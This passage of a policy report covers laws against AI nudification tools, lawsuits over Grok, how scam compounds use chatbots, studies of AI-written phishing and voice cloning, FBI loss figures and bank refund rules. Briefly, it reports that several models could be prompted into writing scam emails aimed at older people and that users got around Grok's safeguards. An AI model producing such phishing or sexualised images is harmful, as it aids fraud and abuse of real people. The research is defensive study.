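Minnesota passed the first ban on AI nudification in the United States. Every state senator and all but one member of the House supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The law, the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them, and it also bans advertising such a service.

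The Minnesota law defines nudifying as altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate body part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which should protect traditional photo-editing software. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

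The UK's ban depends on what a tool is for. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. Hanson and Levitt (2026), two government ministers in the House of Lords, explained that the test is whether a reasonable person would think someone had made or supplied the tool for that purpose. A separate offence covers generators of child sexual abuse images and carries up to five years in prison, according to the UK Government.

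The Act became law on 29 April 2026. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), another law firm's briefing, gives 29 June as its start date, but the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) later marked some provisions as not yet in force, so that date may not apply to the tool ban. The European Union has also decided to ban such tools through an amendment to its AI Act.

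The difference between the Minnesota and UK tests matters most for general-purpose chatbots. Under the UK test, a reasonable person would probably conclude that the makers of an undressing app meant it for undressing people, but might well not conclude that about Grok. Minnesota's test depends on what a service allows users to do, so it can also cover Grok. Minnesota's possible penalties also grow with the number of unlawful uses, and a thousand could in theory cost a company $500 million.

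### xAI's suit against Minnesota

On 27 July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech based on its content and covers too much lawful speech. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* had warned that such a challenge was possible, since the law regulates access to software rather than directly targeting unlawful conduct.

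Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both nudify tools and Grok but thinks xAI is right about the law. He compares the challenged law with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in 2020 under strict scrutiny. To pass that test, a law restricting speech must serve a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means.

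The older law passed because it was narrow. It applied only to people who intentionally shared a private image without consent, when they knew or should have known that the person shown expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, journalism and education.

The nudify ban carefully defines which images it covers but lacks most of those limits. It has no exception for consent, so it applies to a service that lets an adult alter a photo of herself. It also applies even if nobody shares the result and even if the company did not intend the misuse. It exempts only tools that take skill to use.

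Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* (2026) reports that Minnesota argues the law is narrowly tailored. The state also says it acted because of the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that products like Grok generate. Masnick replies that such material was already illegal and that the ban is not limited to pictures of children. The state may have a better argument, which is that consent is hard to check. A website has no easy way to know whether the woman in an uploaded photo has agreed, and a law against sharing can't help until someone has already made the picture.

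xAI told the appeals court that Grok's image tool already has "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). If so, the ban should rarely affect the company, although each failure could still cost it up to $500,000.

It is hard to tell from the early rulings who will win. On 4 September, district judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it to sue. He also found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms strongly favoured the state. He did not assess whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October, the federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence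 order that gave no reasons.

### Suing for damages

Criminal penalties and removal rules don't necessarily compensate victims. The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue in federal court over sexual deepfakes of themselves. They could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared one without consent, asked for and received one, or kept one intending to share it. The defendant must have known there was no consent, or recklessly ignored that possibility. Labelling the picture as fake would not be a defence.

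Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue, starting when they discovered the deepfake or turned 18, whichever was later.

The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by 2 December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a tracker of politicians' positions. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol in November to ask for a vote. If the House does not act before this Congress ends, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill and get it through the Senate again.

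Some groups that care about free speech prefer this approach to rules for platforms. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, argues in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the bill is specific enough to protect online speech from censorship. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, similarly argues that platforms would have no new reason to remove lawful speech, because the bill targets those who make and spread the images. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis warned in 2024 that under an earlier version, platforms making good-faith efforts could face many lawsuits.

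RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, supports the bill because it would give survivors the power to hold offenders accountable. Survivors would still have to find the offender, and the offender would need to have money to pay damages, so a $150,000 judgment against a 15-year-old classmate may be worth very little.

Suing the company that supplied the tool avoids some of these problems. In *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, Masnick (2026) reports that a number of people are suing xAI, arguing that it should be liable for non-consensual images that Grok made. Meanwhile, xAI has begun suing users, alleging that they got around its safeguards.

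These suits raise the unsettled question of whether the user or the company creates the picture. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. A company can argue that the user made the picture by asking for it, while a victim can argue that the company's model produced it. The same question could arise under Minnesota's nudify ban, which leaves Section 230 in place.

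### Whether the laws work

US authorities have begun to use the Take It Down Act. An Ohio man has pleaded guilty in the first federal case over AI deepfakes. In June 2026 the government seized two web addresses, CFake.com and SOCFake.com, in what prosecutors called the first seizure under the Act. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators had identified about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people. The site had 200,000 user accounts and four million views a month. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice and accused him of helping to run it.

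In a second operation in October, the FBI and French authorities seized two sites that sold sexual material of girls, and a 25-year-old suspect was arrested in France (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*). Investigators had known about the sites since 2024. Much of the material was real footage that offenders had hacked, stolen or recorded through social media. Older laws already covered that footage, so the operation is weaker evidence for the value of a deepfake law.

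Both operations show that police can find people who run large sites, at least when another country cooperates, but not whether fewer people are making or seeing sexual deepfakes. The study of forums after MrDeepfakes closed suggests that users can move to another site. That study covers a period about a year before the removal duty began, so it can't show whether the duty works.

Lawsuits against the tools need a similar test. San Francisco sued 16 undressing websites in 2024. To judge whether the suit worked, researchers would have to measure traffic to all nudify tools, because users of those sites may have gone to others. They could compare use in Minnesota with use in neighbouring states, but they would have only two months of data from before the appeals court suspended the ban.

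## How scammers use AI and how much it adds to their takings

Con artists courted lonely people by letter, and phoned grandparents with stories of a grandson in jail, long before AI could clone a voice. The steps have hardly changed. A scammer finds a target, makes contact, builds trust, asks for money and moves it to where the victim can't get it back. AI can help at every step, but much more at some than at others.

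Researchers know a good deal about how scammers use AI in romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The FBI received reports of $7.2 billion in losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. It attributes these scams largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. In August 2023, the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Many of them work in guarded compounds with offices and dormitories.

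For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from this industry. Most were low-level scammers whom traffickers had brought to the compounds, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In the 34 interviews that covered AI, every insider reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. This is good evidence that AI is common in the compounds, but the interviewers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so it doesn't show that every compound uses AI.

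### Finding targets and making first contact

Workers in scam compounds start by contacting as many people as they can. They register social media accounts under bought identities, send "wrong number" texts and ask anyone who answers about their age, job, family and investing experience. Managers use the answers to decide who is worth weeks of effort. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or remain suspicious.

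ChatGPT helps most with language at this stage. Workers use it to translate messages into Spanish, Arabic or French, so a gang can target people whose language none of its workers speak. They also use it to make messages sound as if a well-off professional had written them. A minority of insiders also described trials in which a model wrote varied opening messages.

Experiments on phishing show more clearly how much AI helps with a first message. A phishing message is made to look legitimate so that the recipient will click a link or hand over information. It works better if it mentions the recipient's work or interests, but someone has to look these up. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searches the web for information about a person, writes a profile of them and writes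 an email based on it.

Researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups. Among those sent an ordinary spam message, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

The tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence that AI is as good as they are. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction and still produce a tie by chance. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote each person an individual message.

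Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 people as part of a university's security training. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, compared with 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for emails personalised by people. The researchers chose simple models they could run on their own machines, so a stronger model might close some of the gap between AI and people. All the rates may also be low. Participants knew about the study and had already had security training, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part in the research.

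AI has a much clearer advantage in cost. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write to them by hand, while their tool did the same job for about four cents. A scammer working by hand for eight hours could write to 14 people and, at the 24.2% rate, expect three or four clicks. The tool could write to 1,000 people for $40, and at the 10.0% rate about 100 of them would click.

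This calculation combines results from two experiments, so it is only a rough guide. It also overstates what AI adds, because scammers could already send a thousand generic emails for almost nothing and would get about 39 clicks. AI personalisation therefore adds about 60 clicks, not 96. Some of those who click would then hand over a password or money, but neither experiment measured how many.

Older people lose the most money to online fraud in the United States. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California, who knew only that they were in a study on emails. Each received one to three messages, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a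 real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

The study shows that AI can write phishing emails that fool some older people. It doesn't show that AI fools more of them than a human would, because no group received human-written emails. Heiding and Lermen also asked six of the leading models at the time for scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. For each of the other four, at least one way of asking worked 70% of the time or more.

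### Building trust

After first contact, a compound worker may spend weeks or months chatting with the same person. Workers used to rely on scripts, but now they routinely paste the victim's messages into ChatGPT and ask for a reply. If the victim wants to see who they are talking to, the gang can use face-swapping software on a brief video call. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in October 2024 that mentions of deepfakes had risen more than 600% in the criminal online marketplaces and channels it monitored. The rise suggests that criminals are interested in deepfakes, but it doesn't measure how often they use the software or how much money it brings in.

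In the Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues examined most closely, 87% of about 300 staff worked on first contact and trust-building. Most of this work is typing, so a gang could in principle use AI for it. To test how well this might work, the researchers ran a week-long WhatsApp trial in which each participant chatted with two partners and believed both were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that wrote short messages, made small typing errors and waited before replying.

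On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the trial, about ten (46%) installed the AI's app and about four (18%) installed the human's. Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy, and one called it "a very good listener". However, the two partners recommended different apps, which could explain part of the gap. The university staff were doing this as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas scammers have much more practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings.

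In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied requests for real money. Each of 2,888 people exchanged typed messages with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional fundraisers, or a chatbot that discussed something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and Claude raised it by about 21p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

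These people were giving pennies to a real charity in a study they had agreed to join, so we can't assume the threefold difference would hold for fraud. Hackenburg and colleagues' other experiments, on political opinions, are more informative about why AI persuades. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, both of which would help a scammer.

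The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while champion debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI posing as a human lover has to keep to similar limits, so it may lose much of this advantage, though it could still talk to thousands of people at once.

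Gangs had not fully automated this stage at the time of the interviews. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as models become cheaper and police raid more compounds. Automation could then save some people from forced labour, but it could also expose many more people to fraud.

### Asking for the money

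In romance-baiting, senior staff take over when it is time to get the money. Insiders said this stage was too important to leave to software. The senior staff direct the victim to a fake investment website, which a gang can buy for a little over $200, according to one trafficking survivor. The victim sees profits on the screen and can often withdraw a small sum. The scammers then press for larger deposits and invent fees when the victim tries to take the money out.

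AI matters more when scammers impersonate someone the victim already trusts. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

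The use of AI in this case is well established, although no forensic analysis of the call appears to be public. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the fake participants from existing recordings and prepared the video in advance, so the fake colleagues didn't really converse with the employee. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. The scam would probably have failed without AI, since the employee had doubted the original message until the video call.

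The evidence of voice cloning is much weaker for the call to Jennifer DeStefano, the Arizona mother who heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing but paid the caller nothing. She was sure the voice was her daughter's, but there seems to be no public recording that could settle whether it was cloned. The caller may have used a clone, or an accomplice may have imitated a crying teenager, a trick scammers used before voice cloning existed.

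Voice-cloning software can imitate a person well enough to fool listeners. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time.

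Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training did not make listeners better at telling fake speech from real.

Real calls differ from these tests in ways that could make a fake voice easier or harder to spot. The listeners did not know the speakers, and most clips lasted only a few seconds. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better and may hear more of it. But she is also frightened, the voice is crying, and she has no reason to expect a fake. Calling the relative on a known number is therefore a much safer check than listening closely.

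### Moving the money

AI seems to matter least in laundering. The compounds pass stolen cryptocurrency through long chains of accounts, and insiders described this as another job for trusted staff. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) mentions that scammers use AI to make fake identity documents. These could help launderers open accounts in other people's names, but there are no good figures on how often this happens.

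### What victims reported to the FBI

In 2025 the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime, with losses of $20.877 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of the losses, so their average loss was about twice the average for all complaints.

| Type of complaint | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints of this type |
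|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 | $20,700 |
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $19 million | $30,400 | $40,100 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to trick a company into sending money, much as in the Arup case. The romance category also includes calls like the one to DeStefano. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to those calls in 2025.

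The average loss in the top row is almost twice as high for complaints that mention AI as for all complaints, mostly because more of them involve investment scams, which cost victims far more than other scams. Investment scams account for about 19% of complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. Without them, the average loss is $14,500 when the complaint mentions AI and $13,100 overall. For romance scams, the average is lower when the complaint mentions AI.

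A few large cases can also distort these averages. The Arup fraud took almost as much money as all 135 business email complaints that mentioned AI combined.

AI doesn't appear to have shifted the losses towards older people. Victims aged 60 and over reported 39% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI, compared with 37% of all losses.

The FBI's total of $893 million for AI-related complaints is probably much lower than the actual losses to scams that involve AI, because victims of romance-baiting can't see that the worker messaging them is pasting replies from ChatGPT. If gangs that use ChatGPT took even half of the $7.2 billion lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud, that alone would be about four times the FBI's total.

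That larger figure would still not measure the harm AI adds, because the compounds were already stealing enormous sums with scripts and human typists. ChatGPT adds to the losses when, for example, it lets a worker in Myanmar win the trust of a Spanish-speaking widow the gang could not otherwise have talked to.

### Whether total losses have risen faster

Total losses reported to the FBI have not grown at a faster percentage rate since good chatbots became widely available. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period. They then took three years to double again, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. If AI had greatly increased scammers' takings, growth might be expected to have sped up.

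This is weak evidence against a large effect. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom probably pushed up losses in the earlier years, and without AI, growth might have slowed even more after 2022. The figures also depend on how many victims complain. But they make it hard to argue that AI is the main cause of the rise in fraud, since losses were already growing at most of that rate beforehand.

Official figures from other countries show different trends. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre reported losses of A$2.03 billion in 2024, down 26% from the year before. In Singapore, police recorded losses of about S$1.1 billion in 2024, up roughly 70%. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated 4.2 million fraud incidents in the year to March 2025, up 31%. The survey asks a sample of people about their experiences, so it also counts unreported fraud.

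None of these totals separates scams that used AI from the rest. Scammers targeting Australia and Singapore could use much the same AI tools, yet losses fell by a quarter in Australia and rose by more than half in Singapore. Luck may explain part of the difference, because a few very large thefts can change the total for a country as small as Singapore. Part of it probably also depends on how well banks, phone companies, online platforms and the police stop scams, whether or not the scammers use AI.

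## Rules that make banks, platforms and phone companies stop scams

Fraud is a crime whatever tools the scammer uses, but criminal law does little for victims if the police can't reach the scammer. To arrest someone in a Myanmar scam compound, British police would have to identify him and then get help from whoever controls the area. He may be a trafficked worker whom the gang can replace. By then the money has usually passed through the accounts of "mules", people who receive and move stolen funds for criminals.

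The scam also passes through companies that are much easier to find than the scammer. A platform shows the advertisement, a phone company carries the call, one bank sends the payment and another receives it. These companies can often see warning signs that the victim can't. The receiving bank, for example, may notice that a student's account has taken in five large payments from strangers in a day. But a company that loses nothing when a scam succeeds has less reason to spend money preventing it. Recent rules are meant to change that by making companies compensate victims, or by fining those that take too few precautions.

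| Scheme | Who pays the victim | When | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement rule, in force since October 2024 | Sending and receiving payment firms, half each | A scammer tricked the victim into making a domestic transfer | £85,000 per claim |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024 | The bank if it breached its duties; if not, the phone company if it breached its own | Phishing led to a payment the victim did not authorise | Full loss |
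| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025 | A bank, phone company or platform that breached its duties | The victim's complaint succeeds | No automatic refund |
| EU Payment Services Regulation, not yet law | The victim's payment firm | A scammer posed as the firm, or the firm lacked proper fraud prevention | Full loss |

### How the schemes divide the loss

The UK rule covers "authorised push payment" fraud, in which a scammer deceives someone into sending the money themselves. Refunds used to depend on a voluntary code. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), firms that signed the code returned 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, while other firms returned 17%. The customer's bank must now usually refund them within five business days, though it can deduct up to £100. It then recovers half of the refund from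 the firm that received the money. Before the rule, receiving firms generally paid nothing, so they had little financial reason to look for mule accounts.

Singapore's much narrower scheme covers scams in which a victim enters banking details on a fake website and the scammer uses them to take money. Banks must alert customers to payments, offer a way to freeze an account at once and delay risky actions after someone sets up a new security token. Phone companies must block texts from unauthorised senders and filter out malicious links. If both have met their duties, the victim bears the whole loss.

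Australia's law requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. These duties apply to an industry once the government designates it, and the government chose banks, phone companies and digital platforms to be first. Victims complain to the company, then to an outside complaints body, and receive compensation only if a company failed to meet its duties. Fines can exceed A$50 million.

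The loss figures for 2024 can't show whether either scheme works. Singapore's began only in mid-December that year, and Australia's Parliament passed its law after losses had already fallen by a quarter in a year.

EU negotiators agreed their rules in November 2025. Under the deal, summarised in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a payment firm must refund a customer in full if a scammer posed as one of its employees, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the firm. A firm is also liable for losses if it lacked appropriate fraud prevention. It must check that the name and account number on a payment match, and refuse the payment if they don't. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that member governments approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still has to vote on it.

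Suppose a scammer uses an AI voice to pose as a bank's fraud team and persuades a customer to move her savings to an account he controls in the same country. In the UK she would normally get her money back, up to the limit. The EU rules would also give her a refund. Singapore's scheme would not cover her loss, because she made the payment herself. In Australia the result would depend on whether a company had failed in its duties.

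If she instead bought cryptocurrency on the advice of a man she had met online, as in romance-baiting, the UK rule would usually not apply because it excludes payments to crypto exchanges. The EU refund for impersonation would not apply either, though her bank could still be liable if its fraud prevention was inadequate. Gangs' use of AI is better documented in romance-baiting than in any other scam, yet these rules give its victims some of the weakest protection.

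### What happened in the UK

The best evidence on any of these schemes comes from the UK. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which wrote the UK rule, commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule's first year. The average monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 a month to around 35,000.

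The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics looked at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. This is consistent with firms responding to the new costs, since those with the most fraud had the most to lose. Some of this pattern would also occur by chance, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next. But in interviews, firms described the rule as a major reason for tightening their controls.

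Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of the money lost. The PSR (2026) reports a higher figure, 88% or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026, mostly because it leaves out claims that firms rejected as outside the rule. Only about 301,500 of 438,300 claims qualified. Someone who has just been scammed doesn't yet know whether their claim will qualify, so 65% is the better guide to how much they can expect to get back. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms recorded cases differently.

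Some scammers may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. After several fairly stable years, losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through crypto exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but that increase began well before the rule. Frontier Economics could not tell how much of either increase the rule caused.

Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on fraud prevention, claims handling and administration. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This calculation excludes refunds because they move a loss from a victim to a bank without reducing it.

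Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, assuming these had fallen too. It also subtracted £39 million in case the rule had caused all of the rise in international scams. The result was between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The consultancy thinks the true figure is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly through scammers' use of AI. That is plausible, but the consultancy has no estimate of this growth, so the financial gain is uncertain.

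The sum also leaves out distress. In a PSR survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects, which a refund may not undo. Based on that survey, Frontier Economics estimates that the fall in scams spared about 29,600 people a year from lasting emotional harm.

### Careless customers, blocked payments and cost

The PSR sees no sign that the promise of a refund has made people significantly less careful. UK firms can refuse to pay if a customer did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for this reason over the 18 months.

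That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because firms told Frontier Economics that the test is hard to use even when they believe a customer was careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its cases on this ground, while others rejected none. The low awareness of the policy is a better reason to doubt that carelessness has increased. Only 24% of consumers knew about it in January 2025, and the others can't have taken more risks because of a refund they hadn't heard of. This argument will weaken as awareness grows, so the PSR will need to keep checking whether customers are becoming less careful.

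Some people might also invent a scam to claim a refund. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. A few firms suspected that more claims were false but could not prove it.

Banks can also prevent fraud by delaying or blocking payments, but this frustrates customers making genuine payments, such as for a car. Frontier Economics found that extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those to crypto exchanges and foreign accounts, and that use of the UK's instant payment system kept growing. But total payments could keep growing even if a few thousand people had genuine payments held up. Some in the industry also fear that firms will stop serving customers they consider risky. To judge how common these problems are, the PSR would need figures on how many genuine payments firms block and how many accounts they close.

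The total that firms paid in refunds did not change, because there was less fraud to refund, but the cost was spread unevenly across firms. For most firms in the sample, refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three firms had larger increases, including one of 2.6%. Increases that large could discourage new payment firms from entering the market, though there was no clear sign of this in the first year. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026.

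Banks' stronger complaint is that the UK rule makes only payment firms refund victims, although many scams begin on social media or by phone. The EU deal partly addresses this. If someone tells a platform about fraudulent content and the platform fails to remove it, the platform must compensate payment firms that have refunded the victims. But scammers can take a lot of money through an advertisement before anyone reports it. The deal also requires very large platforms and search engines to check that anyone advertising financial services has permission to offer them, which could stop some scam advertisements before they appear.

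### Scam advertisements and impersonation in the United States

US federal law generally requires banks to refund payments a thief makes from a customer's account, but not payments a scammer persuades the customer to make. Regulators have focused on calls, impersonation and, more recently, advertising.

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent.

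The ruling removed a possible loophole, but the penalties in the New Hampshire case were for breaking other rules. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million after it wrongly vouched for the number they appeared to come from. Both rules would also have applied if an actor had imitated Biden.

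An FTC rule has banned scammers from impersonating governments and businesses since April 2024. The FTC acknowledged that this was already illegal, but the rule lets it seek civil penalties and refunds for victims. The rule does not cover impersonation of individuals, such as a scammer pretending to be a victim's daughter. The FTC proposed adding this in 2024, but its latest notice still calls the rule the "Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses", which suggests that it has not adopted the change.

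On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether to update the rule to deal with platforms' role in promoting scams. It is particularly interested in advertising optimisation, in which a platform's software learns which users respond to an advertisement and shows it to more people like them. If the advertisement is for a fake investment, the software can find likely victims. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that platforms profit from this "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate".

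The FTC's notice did not set out specific changes to the rule, according to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026). Focusing on how platforms optimise advertisements may help the FTC get round Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's content, because the platform itself decides who sees each advertisement. Platforms would probably still argue that Section 230 protects them.

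Platforms also argue that they already remove many scams. WSB-TV reports that Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before users reported them, which leaves about 13 million removed only after a report. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements, 602 million of them for breaking its scam rules, and said it caught over 99% of rule-breaking advertisements before anyone saw them. Even a 1% failure rate could let tens of millions of advertisements through. None of these figures include scams the companies never noticed or measure how much money victims lost.

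FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies could face lawsuits and penalties if they knowingly ignore fraudulent advertisements (Miller, 2026, *US FTC chair warns social media companies over scam ads*). When WSB-TV covered the issue, the agency had not taken enforcement action against Google or Meta over such ads.

The SCAM Act, a bill in Congress, is more specific. According to congress.wiki (2026), it would require platforms to verify advertisers' identities, investigate suspected fraud within 72 hours and remove an advertisement within 24 hours of finding that it breaks the law. A platform that followed a detection programme approved by the FTC could be presumed to comply. Identity checks may be the most useful part, because the investigation deadline starts only after someone suspects fraud. Scammers could still get round the checks by hijacking a genuine advertiser's account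 or paying someone to register one.

### Whether rules aimed at AI add anything

Refund rules and advertising checks have an advantage over rules that apply only to AI because the victim doesn't have to prove that the scammer used AI. A person who loses money to a caller posing as her bank gets the same refund whether or not the voice was cloned, which matters because there may be no recording to examine.

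A duty to label AI-generated voices and videos would add little, since people already committing fraud won't obey it. Hidden watermarks could be more useful if voice-cloning companies built them in, because phone companies and platforms could then check for them automatically. But the watermarks would have to survive the poor sound quality of a phone call, and scammers could switch to software that doesn't add them.

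Consent checks can stop scams earlier, before a voice is cloned. The cloning company can ask the speaker to read out a randomly chosen sentence, then compare that voice with the uploaded recording. This would stop a scammer who has only a clip of someone's voice from social media, while a consent box to tick would not. In 2025 the US non-profit Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical way to ensure the speaker had agreed.

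These checks would cost little and make voice cloning harder for casual scammers, which no bank rule does. They can't stop gangs that run freely available software on their own computers. They would also affect only a small part of reported fraud, because fake-emergency calls account for a tiny share of the losses reported to the FBI. Voice clones do appear in other scams, though.

Making toolmakers liable could reach further. In 2024 the FTC asked whether it should be unlawful to supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that they are being used for harmful impersonation. The agency gave AI platforms as an example. In its *APA Comments*, the privacy group EPIC supported the idea, arguing that such suppliers often act as gatekeepers and that romance scams could hardly operate at their current scale if dating sites didn't let scammers in.

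The law firm ArentFox Schiff objects in *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* that companies can't easily predict when the FTC will decide they had "reason to know". This is a serious problem for general chatbots, because a worker in a scam compound who asks ChatGPT to translate a friendly message into Spanish looks much like anyone else making that request. The test is much easier to apply to a company that advertises live face-swapping in a criminal marketplace or keeps serving a customer after repeated fraud reports. The test would also apply to payment processors and dating sites, so the FTC could use it against AI companies without writing a separate rule for AI.

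## What companion chatbots do to their users' loneliness and dependence

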